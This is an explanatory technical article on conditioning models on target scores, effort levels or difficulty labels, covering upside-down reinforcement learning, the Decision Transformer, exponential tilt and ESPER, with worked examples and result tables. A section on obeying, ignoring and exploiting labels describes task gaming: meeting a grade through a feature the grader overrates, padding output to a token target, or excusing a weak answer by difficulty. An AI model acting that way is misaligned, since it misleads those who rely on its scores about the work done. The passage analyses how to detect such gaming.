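# Telling a model the score or difficulty to aim for, in training and in use

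## What it means to condition a model on a score, an effort level or a difficulty

Conditioning a model on a score means including the score in its input, during both training and use. Suppose a school has ten thousand essays, each graded from 1 to 10 by a teacher. A developer puts the grade at the top of each essay and trains a language model to predict the text that follows, word by word. One training example might have a "3" before a rambling page with no argument, and another a "9" before a good essay. When a user later types a topic and the number 10, the model continues with the kind of text that followed a 10 in training.

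This procedure doesn't teach the model that 10 is better than 3. In training, the number records how a teacher scored a finished essay, while in use, the user types it to request an essay of that quality. The model performs the same operation in both cases, so the method works only to the extent that the teacher's scores reflect what the user wants. If the teacher overrated long essays, a request for a 10 is partly a request for a long essay. The model may also have learnt to ignore the number if the topic and opening lines already predict the rest of an essay well.

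The number at the top is a conditioning label, meaning any score, attribute, effort level or difficulty that a model receives as input alongside the task.

### Predicting with the score, or maximising it

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. A policy is the rule by which an agent or model chooses its next action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines it as a function from each state of the environment to a probability distribution over actions. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network. A reward is a number that rates an action or a state, and the return is the total reward over an episode, or complete attempt. In a game, rewards may arrive at every step. The return-to-go is the part of the return still to be collected. The setup for language models is usually simpler. As Lambert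 describes it, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is a single action, and one reward arrives at the end. For the essay writer, the topic is the state, the essay is the action, and the grade is both the reward and the return.

People are slow to score outputs, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to do it. The reward model usually learns from human judgements. Lambert cautions that its score is only a proxy for what people want.

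In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model writes an essay, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring essays more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Over many rounds, the policy moves towards the highest expected return. The score guides every adjustment, but the model never receives it as an input. Training therefore produces a single policy optimized for high scores, and a user who wants an essay that would score a 6 has no way to ask for one.

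The conditioned model learns by supervised prediction. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the quantity that training minimises as

−Σ log π(a | s, g),

where the sum runs over every step of every recorded attempt, π is the policy, a is the action in the record, s is the state and g is the return that the attempt earned. Training makes each recorded action more probable, good or bad, given the state and the return together. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, describe the change as a swap: the return stops being the thing to predict or maximise and becomes an input, while the action becomes the thing to predict. When the policy is put to work, the user or the developer supplies a target return in place of the recorded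 one.

Many of these systems take the label from the attempt itself, which is called hindsight labelling. If an agent aims for a 9 but earns a 4, the developer labels the attempt 4 and uses it as an example of how to earn a 4. In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) reason that actions that led to a mediocre return are poor examples of how to get the most reward, but ideal examples of how to get a mediocre return. The developer can therefore train on every attempt and needs no expert demonstrations.

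*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) points out that this kind of training teaches a model to predict which action went with a result, whereas the developer wants to control the result by finding the action that makes it most likely. A small calculation shows how much the two actions can differ.

### The identity behind the cases

With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit it, the trained policy is simply a conditional probability, and Bayes' rule splits it into factors:

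p(action | situation, label) = p(action | situation) × p(label | situation, action) ÷ p(label | situation)

The first factor on the right is how often the people or agents behind the data took this action in this situation. The second is how often the label appeared when they did. The divisor is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the left side is proportional to the product of the two factors. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive this for policies that take a return as input. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the same expression, called an importance-weighted behaviour policy, but uses probability densities because its returns vary continuously. The label need not be a number. For language models, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, replace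 the situation with an instruction, the action with a response and the label with a written comment.

Suppose the pupils planned 20 per cent of the essays before writing them and started the other 80 per cent at once. Of the planned essays, 30 per cent earned a 10, compared with 5 per cent of the unplanned ones.

| | Planned | Unplanned |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all essays | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chance of a 10 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
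| Product of the two | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Share when the label is "10" | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The products add up to 0.10, the overall share of 10s, and dividing each product by 0.10 gives the last row. A model conditioned on "10" therefore writes the planned kind of essay 60 per cent of the time, three times as often as the pupils did.

The label has re-weighted behaviour that was already in the data. If no pupil had ever planned, the first factor would be zero, and no label could raise it. The re-weighting is also only partial: the pupils earned a 10 on 10 per cent of their essays, and the conditioned model earns one on 20 per cent (0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05), but a policy that maximised the chance of a 10 would always plan and would earn one on 30 per cent. The conditioned model still writes unplanned essays 40 per cent of the time because it reproduces the mix of essays that earned a 10, and 40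 per cent of those were unplanned.

The same calculation applies to other scores. If 10 per cent of the planned essays and 40 per cent of the unplanned ones had earned a 3, requesting a 3 would reduce the planned share to about 6 per cent. The formula gives no answer for an 11, because that label never occurs and the calculation divides zero by zero. A real network given such a label still produces something by extending whatever pattern it has found between labels and actions, but the formula guarantees nothing about the result. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' guarantees therefore apply only when the requested return has some minimum probability in the data.

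Long outputs from a conditioned model may not be "already in the data". An essay involves thousands of small choices, and a model that re-weights each of them can produce an essay that no pupil wrote. Networks also carry over what they learn from one label to its neighbours, and Kumar and colleagues rely on this when they ask for returns higher than most of those on record. Luo and colleagues make a similar assumption about language. A model trained on many mixed comments, some praising an answer's correctness and others its brevity, may be able to produce an answer that is both correct and brief when the label specifies both, even if hardly any response in the data earned such a comment. How far this generalization extends has to be tested by experiment, because it doesn't follow from the identity.

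Conditioning is closely related to reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues show that the policy conditioned on favourable feedback is also the policy that exactly maximises a reward, the logarithm of p(label | situation, action), minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly has the same two parts, but the developer chooses the coefficient on the penalty. Conditioning is equivalent to fixing that coefficient at 1. A coefficient of one half would raise the share of planned essays from 60 per cent to 90, and the share approaches 100 per cent as the coefficient falls towards zero.

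A developer can also reach 90 per cent by conditioning twice. The developer has the model write essays under the label "10", has them graded afresh, and trains the model on the results. The starting shares are now 60 and 40, and the same arithmetic gives 90 and 10. Luo and colleagues' method includes such a stage. But conditioning again is not safe in general. Eysenbach and colleagues construct a case in which two goals call for different actions in the same situation. The agent pursues both, pools all its attempts, and relabels them by outcome. Pooling averages two fairly good policies into one, and the re-weighting that follows recovers only part of the loss, so the agent's returns end up about 13 per cent lower than at the start. The essay example avoids this problem because the model wrote every new essay in pursuit of the same grade.

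The factor p(label | situation, action) measures how often a result came after an action, whatever the reason. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes the conditioned policy as predicting which action usually came next, assuming that the desired outcome will happen. The factor doesn't distinguish results due to skill from those due to chance or a careless grader. If "planned" in the table were replaced with "padded with quotations" and the numbers stayed the same, the model would pad 60 per cent of its essays.

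### A result, a resource and a fact

A score specifies a result to reach. Whether an attempt reached it is known only at the end and depends partly on things outside the model's control, such as the grader or the dice in a game. A score also gives little information about how to reach it. Luo and colleagues give the example of a correct but redundant answer and a compact one full of typing errors, which might both receive 0.8, so a target of 0.8 gives the model no basis for choosing between them.

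An effort label tells a model how much of a resource to use. Some reasoning models, which write out a reasoning trace before their final answer, accept an effort setting, given as a level such as "low", a fraction, or a number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). For agents that act step by step, the corresponding label is the number of steps allowed. Srivastava and colleagues combine this label with a target return in a toy environment of four states. From the same starting state, an agent asked for a return of 1 in one step should take one action, while an agent asked for a return of 1 over two steps should take the other, which earns 2 on the first step and leads to a loss of 1 on the second.

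A model has far more control over its effort, measured here by trace length, than over its grade. If the action is the entire trace, p(label | situation, action) is 1 for traces of the stated length and 0 for all others, so conditioning by hindsight keeps every recorded trace of that length, regardless of quality. On an easy problem, the very long traces may well be the ones in which the writer got lost, and a model conditioned on great length would then imitate getting lost. For extra effort to improve quality, the data must contain long traces in which the extra work was useful.

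A difficulty label describes the task. If the label depends only on the task and the model can read the whole task, the label is equally probable whichever action follows. The ratio in the formula is then 1, and an ideal model should behave identically under "easy" and "hard". The label can change behaviour only under other conditions, such as when the people who solved the recorded problems saw it and adjusted their work to it. Whoever assigned the label may also have looked at the attempts and called a problem hard because solvers failed or took a long time, in which case the label carries information about results or effort. An actual network may also fail to recognise difficulty from the problem text and so benefit from being told.

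### Obeying, ignoring and exploiting a label

A model obeys a label when its behaviour changes with the label as the label's author intended. It ignores the label when the label doesn't change its behaviour. It exploits the label when it produces the stated quantity, or acts on the stated fact, in a way that defeats the author's purpose.

| Label | Obeying | Ignoring | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
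| Result: "grade 10" | Essays worth a 10 on request, and essays worth a 4 when the label is 4 | The same essays at every grade | A 10 earned through a feature that the grader overrates |
| Resource: "2,000 tokens" | A trace near that length in which the added text does some work | The same length at every setting | Repetition up to the stated length |
| Fact: "hard" | A more careful method, or more checking | The same approach under either label | A poor answer, with the difficulty as the excuse |

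A model can follow a score label perfectly without performing well, for example by writing a weak essay when the label is 4. Researchers who study target returns look for return alignment, which is how closely the achieved return follows the target return across the whole range, from low targets to high ones.

Changing the label on a fixed task and comparing the outputs easily shows whether a model ignores the label. Deciding when ignoring it is a fault is harder. If the model ignores a requested grade, the user loses their only control. But ignoring the label "easy" is correct when the problem is actually hard, because a difficulty label, unlike a request, is a factual claim that can be false.

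Exploiting is harder to catch because the obvious measurement misses it. If the reward model overrates length, the grades it awards can rise in a perfect straight line with the grades requested while the essays merely get longer. Only a second measure, such as another grader or a person who reads the essays, can distinguish this from obedience. A token count also needs a second measure, because a model can match it exactly with filler. Such behaviour is a form of task gaming, which means satisfying the letter or the check of a task without doing the work that was asked for.

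Conditioning and maximising differ somewhat in how they lead a model to exploit flaws in a score. A policy that maximises a flawed score keeps generating new attempts and reinforcing those that score well, so it can find flaws nobody had seen before. A policy trained once on a fixed set of records mostly inherits the flaws that past attempts had already exploited, in proportion to how often they led to high scores. This gives some protection, which weakens each time the model's own high-scoring outputs are added to the training data.

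## Agents commanded to reach a stated return: upside-down reinforcement learning and the Decision Transformer

Upside-down reinforcement learning feeds an agent's own best attempts back into its training data. Jürgen Schmidhuber, of the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, set out the principles in a 2019 report, and Srivastava and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, built the first working version. Many researchers had doubted that supervised learning could solve reinforcement-learning problems. Barto and Dietterich wrote in 2004 that there was in general no way to convert a reinforcement-learning problem into a supervised one, because the agent learns how good its action was but not which action would have been best. Hindsight labelling avoids this difficulty because every recorded action is a correct example for the return the agent got.

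### Upside-down reinforcement learning, step by step

The agent receives two labels as its command, a target return and the number of steps in which to collect it (the horizon). Training runs in a loop.

1. The agent plays a few episodes at random. A buffer stores them and, once full, keeps only the episodes with the highest returns.
2. The training program picks a stored episode and a moment in it, adds up the rewards from that moment to the end, and counts the remaining steps. These two numbers become the command, and the network learns to predict the action that the agent took at that moment.
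3. The program takes the best episodes in the buffer and computes the mean and standard deviation of their returns. It draws a new target at random between the mean and one standard deviation above it, and sets the horizon to the episodes' average length.
4. The agent plays new episodes under these commands. After each step, the program subtracts the reward from the target and one from the horizon. The finished episodes enter the buffer under the returns they really earned, and the loop goes back to step 2.

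If the best episodes average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, the next commands lie between 100 and 115. An agent told to reach 112 might earn 90 or 118. Either episode is a valid training example, but the 118 is more likely to stay in the buffer, and it raises the next commands. The supervised step does not favor high returns, so returns improve only through the choice of which episodes to keep and which commands to issue. Srivastava and colleagues warn that poorly chosen commands can slow learning or stall it.

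Their four-state environment, mentioned earlier, is small enough to work through in full. From state s₀, action a₁ earns 2 and leads to s₁, while a₂ earns 1 and ends the episode. From s₁, the only action is a₃, which loses 1 and ends the episode. A table can hold everything an agent needs to know:

| State | Target return | Horizon | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 2 | 1 | a₁ |
| s₀ | 1 | 1 | a₂ |
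| s₀ | 1 | 2 | a₁ |
| s₁ | −1 | 1 | a₃ |

Under a command of 1 over two steps, the agent takes a₁ and earns 2. Subtracting that reward leaves a command of −1 in one step, so the agent follows the fourth row and takes the loss, even though it had already earned more than the original command. The table has no row for a return of 3. If a₂ also earned 2, both actions would satisfy the command in the first row, and the correct output would be a probability for each.

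Srivastava and colleagues compared their upside-down agents with two standard algorithms: DQN, which predicts the return of each action, and A2C, which shifts the policy towards actions that turn out better than predicted. Every agent trained for ten million steps, and each result came from 20 runs. On a simulated moon landing with rewards at every step, the upside-down agents learnt to land but lagged behind DQN and A2C. They beat both at dodging fireballs in a game built on *Doom*. The researchers then changed the moon landing so that the whole reward arrived at the end. The upside-down agents now learnt faster and more reliably than DQN and A2C, even though the task and the total return for any sequence of actions had not changed.

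The trained agents also responded to commands for lower returns, with some exceptions. On both versions of the moon landing task, randomly chosen agents showed a strong correlation between the commanded and achieved returns, although later stages of training had used only episodes with returns near the top. Another agent landed well under almost any command and did worse only when the target was very low. In the fireball game, the agents only partly followed the command. Monsters appear at random in that game, returns below about 200 are impossible, and the difficulty increases with time.

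Kumar, Peng and Levine arrived at much the same method in the same month and called it reward-conditioned policies. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits the idea to all three 2019 papers. Kumar and colleagues' experiments were less encouraging about plain conditioning. According to *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021), those results suggested that the method also needed advantage weighting, which makes actions that did better than expected count for more in training.

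### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, removed the practice loop. They worked in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and can't gather more. They also replaced the simple network with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Each episode becomes a sequence of triples:

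R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here R̂ is the return-to-go calculated from the recorded rewards, s is the state, and a is the action. The network learns to predict each action from the current return-to-go and state and the triples before them. In most of the experiments, the input is limited to 20 to 50 steps.

In use, the developer supplies the first return-to-go as the target. The network produces an action, the environment returns a reward, and the program subtracts that reward from the target before the next step. For example, an agent that scores 4 points towards a target of 90 continues with a target of 86. Chen and colleagues gave the network the return-to-go instead of individual rewards because they wanted its actions to depend on future return. The command doesn't include a horizon, but the network receives the current step number.

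The Decision Transformer paper's introductory example is finding the shortest path through a network of 20 points joined by one-way links. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal, so a return-to-go of −3 means the goal is three steps away. The training data consisted of 1,000 random walks of ten steps, with no demonstrations of good routes. After training, the model generated paths close to the shortest possible length.

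The model had to choose its own target here because it was not given the length of the shortest path. It first predicted how probable each return-to-go was from the current point, based on the random walks. The program then multiplied each probability by (11 − path length)¹⁰, a weight that favoured short paths. A three-step path got about 110 times the weight of a six-step path, but a path length with a predicted probability of zero stayed at zero. Of the resulting routes, 15.8 per cent appeared nowhere in the data, and the model had assembled them from pieces of different walks, an ability known as stitching. The rest could have been copied from a stretch of a single random walk.

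### The results of 2021 and the targets behind them

For the main experiments, Chen and colleagues went back to setting the target by hand. They trained on four Atari video games, using 500,000 recorded steps per game, or 1 per cent of the practice history of a DQN agent. The natural control is imitation, also called behaviour cloning, in which the same network learns to predict actions without receiving any return. The strongest conventional rival was Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which predicts returns and deliberately underestimates them where the data offer little support. The scores are game points, averaged over three training runs for the first two methods:

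| Game | Target given | Decision Transformer | Imitation, no target | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 90 | 76.9 | 40.9 | 61.1 |
| Qbert | 2,500 | 2,216 | 2,464 | 14,012 |
| Pong | 20 | 17.1 | 9.7 | 19.3 |
| Seaquest | 1,450 | 1,129 | 969 | 779 |

The average score fell somewhat short of the target in every game. The label clearly helped in Breakout and Pong, made a small difference in Seaquest, and had no detectable effect in Qbert, where scores varied by about 1,500 points between runs. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100, the Decision Transformer scored 268 in Breakout, 106 in Pong, 15 in Qbert and 2.5 in Seaquest.

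Chen and colleagues also tested the Decision Transformer on simulated walking and running robots from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline learning. Across nine datasets, on a scale where an expert scores 100, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL averaged 63.9. But the CQL scores came from an earlier paper that had used an older, faulty version of the datasets. When Emmons and colleagues reran CQL on the corrected version of the same nine datasets, it averaged 80.6.

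The advantage under delayed rewards has held up better, since it appeared in two separate experiments with different agents. Chen and colleagues withheld all rewards until the end of the episode on three datasets for Hopper, a one-legged robot. On one of them, the Decision Transformer's score went from 107.6 to 107.3, while CQL's fell from 111.0 to 9.0. Srivastava and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on the moon landing task. A method that learns by passing reward predictions backwards from step to step has trouble when the only reward is far away, whereas hindsight labelling attaches the final result directly to every action in the episode.

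Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range and plotted the achieved return against it. The two correlated strongly on every task tested. In Pong and for two of the robots, HalfCheetah and Walker, the achieved return matched the target almost perfectly.

The plots also covered targets higher than any return in the data. Chen and colleagues report that in some Atari games, such as Seaquest, the model could make use of such targets, and they conclude that it can sometimes extrapolate. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the recorded returns and the game scores may be in different units. Chen and colleagues describe their Seaquest target of 1,450 as about five times the best return in the data, which would put that best return near 290. But plain imitation averaged 969 points, and a model that imitates the data is unlikely to average three times the best return in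 it. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) note in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* that the records they took from the same Atari collection cap every reward at 1, however many points the move earned. The same mismatch appears in Qbert, so neither game reliably shows how far beyond its data the model went.

Emmons and colleagues found a much less regular response with their own, simpler network. They trained it on Walker episodes from two sources, a mediocre policy and an expert one. A target of 100 produced a return of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. Across the range of targets, the achieved returns matched only the two levels in the data. Chen and colleagues' Walker plot used the practice history of a single agent as it improved, which probably contains a wider spread of returns. The wider spread could explain much of the closer match between target and return in their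 plot, although the networks differed too. Researchers went on to study weak response to the target as a separate problem.

### Which ingredient matters

Emmons and colleagues tested how much of this performance depended on the transformer. They called the whole family of methods RvS, short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning. Their version was a plain network with two hidden layers that received the current state and one conditioning label, with no memory of earlier steps. The label was either the average reward over the rest of the episode or a goal, such as a location to reach. They compared it with the Decision Transformer, CQL, imitation, and imitation of only the best episodes, which for the robots meant the top 10 per cent by return. The first column below averages the nine walking and running datasets. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze,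 and in Kitchen, a robot arm must complete several household tasks.

| Method | Walking and running | AntMaze | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of everything | 51.9 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| Imitation of the best episodes | 74.0 | 41.4 | 36.7 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 19.8 | not tested |
| Small network, return as label | 71.7 | 25.6 | 1.0 |
| Small network, goal as label | not tested | 53.5 | 54.0 |
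| CQL, rerun | 80.6 | 11.4 | 18.9 |

On the walking and running tasks, the small network came within three points of the transformer, so sequence modelling contributed little there. Emmons and colleagues found that network size mattered more. Their best networks were generally larger than those common in reinforcement learning, which makes sense because a conditioned network has to store mediocre behaviour as well as good. They suggest that Kumar and colleagues may have needed advantage weighting because it makes the data easier for a small network to fit.

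The choice of label mattered even more. In Kitchen, the network with a goal as its label scored 54.0, while the same kind of network with a return scored 1.0, far below imitation with no label. In AntMaze, the goal label doubled the score. Emmons and colleagues speculate that a location helps the network generalise across space, whereas a return doesn't indicate where to go. The comparison somewhat favours goals, because the researcher must know what the agent is rewarded for to supply one. The CQL figures also need caution, because its developers had published scores of about 50 on both AntMaze and Kitchen, which the rerun didn't reproduce.

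In the second row of the table, imitating only the best 10 per cent of the data worked as well on the walking and running tasks as training on all of it with return labels, which casts doubt on the value of conditioning. Emmons and colleagues conclude that the conditioned network was in effect using the label to select a subset of the demonstrations to copy. Chen and colleagues had noticed the same thing in their own robot experiments, but filtering failed in Atari, where data were scarce. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, imitating the top 10 per cent of the Pong data scored 2.5, imitating all of it scored 85, and conditioning scored 106. With a label, the network can learn from poor episodes what the game looks like and how it responds, without reproducing the poor play.

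Memory also helped in Atari games. When Chen and colleagues cut the transformer's input to a single step, its Pong score fell from 106 to 2.5 and its Breakout score from 268 to 74. They suggest that earlier steps help the network identify which of the many policies in the data it is continuing. The finding that a small network does about as well therefore applies to robot tasks in which the state already contains most of what the agent needs. Emmons and colleagues did not test it on video games.

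Neither architecture did well when good behaviour was absent from the data. On walking and running datasets produced by random actions, the Decision Transformer averaged 3.9, the small network 3.8 and CQL 10.1. Random data can be enough for some tasks. In a small puzzle where an agent must pick up a key and later open a door, Chen and colleagues' model learnt from 10,000 random episodes to succeed 95 per cent of the time, because about 3 per cent of random attempts succeed and the label distinguishes them from the failures. Random actions almost never produce even a short stretch of good running, so the agent would have to build a good run from fragments. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still names this stitching as the central limitation of these methods.

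### Choosing a target when nobody knows what is reachable

*Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) says that in the original method a human specifies the target return, which requires some idea of what returns are possible. Chen and colleagues based their robot targets on expert performance, except for HalfCheetah, where they found that half the expert level worked better because the data were weaker. Emmons and colleagues tuned the target separately for each task and settled on values from 40 to 110. This tuning involves trying the policy out, which a developer limited to recorded data can't do. Emmons and colleagues left how to choose a target in that situation as an open problem.

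Lee and colleagues solved it for their purposes by having the model propose the target. They changed the order of the sequence so that the return comes after the observation, and trained the model to predict the return as well as the action. At every step, the trained model first gives a probability for each possible return R, given what has happened so far. The program then multiplies that probability by

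exp(κ × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)),

where R_low and R_high are the ends of the range of returns and κ sets the strength of the preference for high ones. It rescales the products to add up to one, draws a target from them, and has the model choose an action for that target. Later work calls this exponential tilt. Lee and colleagues set κ to 10.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose returns range from 0 to 100 and the model predicts that the current game will most likely end at 20:

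| Return | Model's probability | Weight at κ = 10 | Probability after the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.70 | 7.4 | 0.025 |
| 60 | 0.29 | 403 | 0.576 |
| 90 | 0.01 | 8,103 | 0.399 |
| 100 | 0.000001 | 22,026 | 0.0001 |

The program will almost always choose 60 or 90. It almost never chooses 100, because the training data contain hardly any examples of that return from this position. With κ at zero, the program would choose 20 most of the time, and the model would play like the average of its records. The program chooses again at each step, so the target falls after a bad mistake and rises after good luck.

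The calculation has the same form as the identity for conditioned policies. Lee and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule by assuming an "expert" label whose probability rises exponentially with the return, so sampling a tilted target amounts to conditioning on that label. It also has the same weakness as conditioning when outcomes depend on chance, since a gamble that occasionally succeeds raises the probability of a high return. The early experiments revealed little of this weakness because, as Paster and colleagues point out, offline methods had mostly been tested in environments with little or no randomness.

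Lee and colleagues trained a single model on 41 Atari games, using 4.1 billion steps recorded as DQN agents improved from beginner to expert level. On a scale where random play is 0 per cent and human play is 100, the model averaged 126 per cent over the middle half of the games, compared with 101 for the play in its training data. An otherwise identical model trained without returns did worse in 31 of the 41 games, which is the most direct evidence that the return label, and not just the network, improved the play. Models specialised in single games still did better. The cost of training limited the researchers to one run.

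They also tested whether the weaker episodes were worth keeping. A smaller model trained on all the data did better than one trained only on the top 10 per cent of episodes, and it also beat imitation of those episodes. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' Atari result and extends it to far more data.

*Long-Context Language Decision Transformers and Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (Gontier, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to language. It used five games from Jericho, a collection of text adventures in which the player reads descriptions and types commands such as "open door". A pretrained language model learnt to write a goal number, then the next action, then the game's next message. For training data, the researchers followed a perfect walkthrough partway and then took 100 random steps, which gave about 1,000 episodes of mixed quality per game.

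Their version of the tilt picks the return with the highest product instead of drawing one at random. With no tilt, the agent chose the most common return in its data and played badly. A weak tilt helped a little, but the results remained unstable. The two strongest settings matched an agent given each game's maximum score as its target. However, the agent had trained on these same games, with returns expressed as a percentage of the maximum score and a perfect episode among the examples, so a game with an unfamiliar scale would be a harder test.

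Because the model now produces its own label, the label no longer has to be something a person could calculate during play. Gontier and colleagues compared the return-to-go with three alternatives: the next reward, the final score, and the average reward over the remaining steps. The return-to-go came last, with 26.7 per cent of the maximum score on average, against 33.7 to 36.6 per cent for the others. Almost the entire gap comes from the game *Enchanter*, where the return-to-go earned 45 points and the alternatives between 175 and 235. Without *Enchanter*, all four labels average between 30.6 and 31.3 per cent, so the scores don't support the paper's conclusion that the return-to-go performs poorly in all the games.

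The user of an ordinary Decision Transformer can ask for a poor game or a good one. With exponential tilt, the agent always aims high, and the user has only a general setting for how high. Lee and colleagues' comparison with imitation and the text-game scores both measure whether the agent plays well, but not whether the achieved return follows the chosen target.

### Generating a whole policy from a command

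More recent work has returned to explicit commands. In *Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators*, Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues (2025) trained a network that takes a target return once and outputs all the weights of a second network, which then plays the episode without receiving any target. In the methods above, a single network receives the target at every step and uses it to choose each action.

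The training loop resembles the original one from 2019. The generator produces a policy for a commanded return, the program adds random noise to the policy's weights, and the policy plays. A buffer stores the weights with the return they earned. The generator then learns, for each recorded return, to output weights close to the ones that earned it. The buffer sorts policies into bands by return so that many similar policies don't dominate training. An earlier system, GoGePo, also generated policies from commands but needed a second network to estimate how good each policy was. Hindsight labelling makes that network unnecessary.

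Di Ventura and colleagues tested their generator on three simulated control tasks. It reached the maximum return of 1,000 in balancing a pole, though more slowly than GoGePo. It averaged 300 to GoGePo's 320 with a swimming robot, and matched GoGePo at about 2,070 on Hopper. In some of the tasks, its final results varied more between runs than GoGePo's. When the researchers varied the commanded return, the achieved return followed it closely across the range, and they report that the generator could produce policies for returns it had not seen in training. The tasks are small, and the plots average only five runs.

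The approach has a weakness that conditioning on actions doesn't have in the same form. Two policies can earn the same return with completely different weights, and a generator trained to come as close as possible to both will output their average, which may play badly. Di Ventura and colleagues rarely saw this happen. They suggest that the generator's starting weights push all its policies towards a similar internal arrangement, so the average of two still works, but they did not test that explanation.

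## Why asking for a high return can select lucky gambles

In most of the tasks described so far, an agent that repeats a recorded sequence of actions earns roughly the recorded return. When outcomes depend on chance, however, a high return in the data may be due to luck, and a policy trained to copy the actions that preceded high returns also copies gambles that happened to succeed.

### A gamble that sometimes pays the requested amount

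Paster and colleagues isolate the problem in an environment with one step and three actions. Action a₂ always gives a reward of 1. The other two are gambles that sometimes give a positive reward but have a negative average, −2.5 for a₁ and about −5 for a₀. The training data come from an agent that chose each action a third of the time.

Among the recorded attempts that earned exactly 1, a third took a₁ and two-thirds took a₂. These proportions imply that a₁ pays 1 half the time, so it must lose 6 on average the other half, and that a₀ never pays exactly 1. Bayes' rule then gives the behaviour of a policy with a target return of 1:

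| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance of a return of 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Product of the two | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Share when the target is 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Average return of the action | −5 | −2.5 | 1 |

The policy gambles on a₁ a third of the time and averages −0.17 (−2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3), although a₂ would deliver the requested amount every time. A higher target can lower the average further. If only a₀ can pay a larger prize, a policy asked for that prize always takes a₀ and averages −5.

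More data would not help, because the table already uses the exact probabilities that infinite records would give. The attempts that earned 1 include every win from a₁ and none of its losses, so a policy trained on them gets no examples of a₁ failing. Paster and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, where new tiles appear at random. A Decision Transformer trained on all 5 million recorded steps played no better than one trained on 5 per cent of the records.

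### Labelling attempts by what the agent controls

Their repair, called ESPER, changes the label and leaves the rest of the method alone. It has three phases.

1. One network reads each recorded attempt and assigns it to a cluster. A second network tries to predict the environment's next state from the history, the latest action and the cluster. The first network trains to make that prediction worse, so it learns to keep information about luck out of the clusters. Putting every attempt into one cluster would achieve this trivially, so the first network must also choose clusters that help a third network predict the agent's actions.
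2. The program computes the average return in each cluster and labels every attempt with its cluster's average.
3. An ordinary conditioned policy trains on the new labels.

Writing c for the cluster, the first phase trains the clustering network to minimise

−β₁ log p(aₜ | sₜ, c) + β₂ log p(sₜ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ, c),

where β₁ and β₂ set the balance between the two aims. The first term falls when the cluster reveals what the agent does, and the second falls when the cluster is useless for predicting how the environment responds. In the gambling environment, a good clustering puts all attempts with the same action together. Wins and losses on a₁ then share the label −2.5, only a₂ has the label 1, and a policy asked for 1 always takes a₂.

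Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a policy can meet a target every time if and only if the target carries no extra information about what the environment will do next, given the whole history so far. An earlier draft claimed this for policies that see only the current state. The developers of another method, Dichotomy of Control, found a counterexample, so the corrected theorem requires a policy with memory. Policies without memory still worked well with ESPER in practice.

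The experiments used the gambling environment, 2048 and the board game Connect Four. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except for a 20 per cent chance of failing to block the rightmost column. The agent moves first, so it can force a win with careful play. It can also try to stack four pieces on the right, which works only if the opponent fails to block. Half the training data came from a player that used only this strategy. The scores below are each method's best average return over three training runs, and the highest possible score is 1 in every task.

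| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper also gives a second figure for the Decision Transformer in Connect Four, at most 0.2 (a 60 per cent win rate). The lower figure seems more likely, since a small network with the same return labels scored 0.24. CQL solves the gambling task because it estimates each action's average return, which includes the losses.

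ESPER also improved return alignment. In Connect Four, its agent almost always won or lost as requested, and in 2048, changing the target could move its win rate between 30 and 80 per cent. In environments without chance, every attempt can have its own cluster, and the method reduces to ordinary return conditioning. On the nine walking and running datasets, ESPER averaged 64 and the Decision Transformer 63. ESPER's main weakness is its first phase, which needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment and can produce different clusters from one run to the next.

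### The conditions for a guarantee

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out when an ordinary return label is safe. Their theorem concerns episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and a policy fitted perfectly to unlimited data. It makes three assumptions:

- **Coverage.** From every starting state, a share of at least α of the recorded attempts earned exactly the target return.
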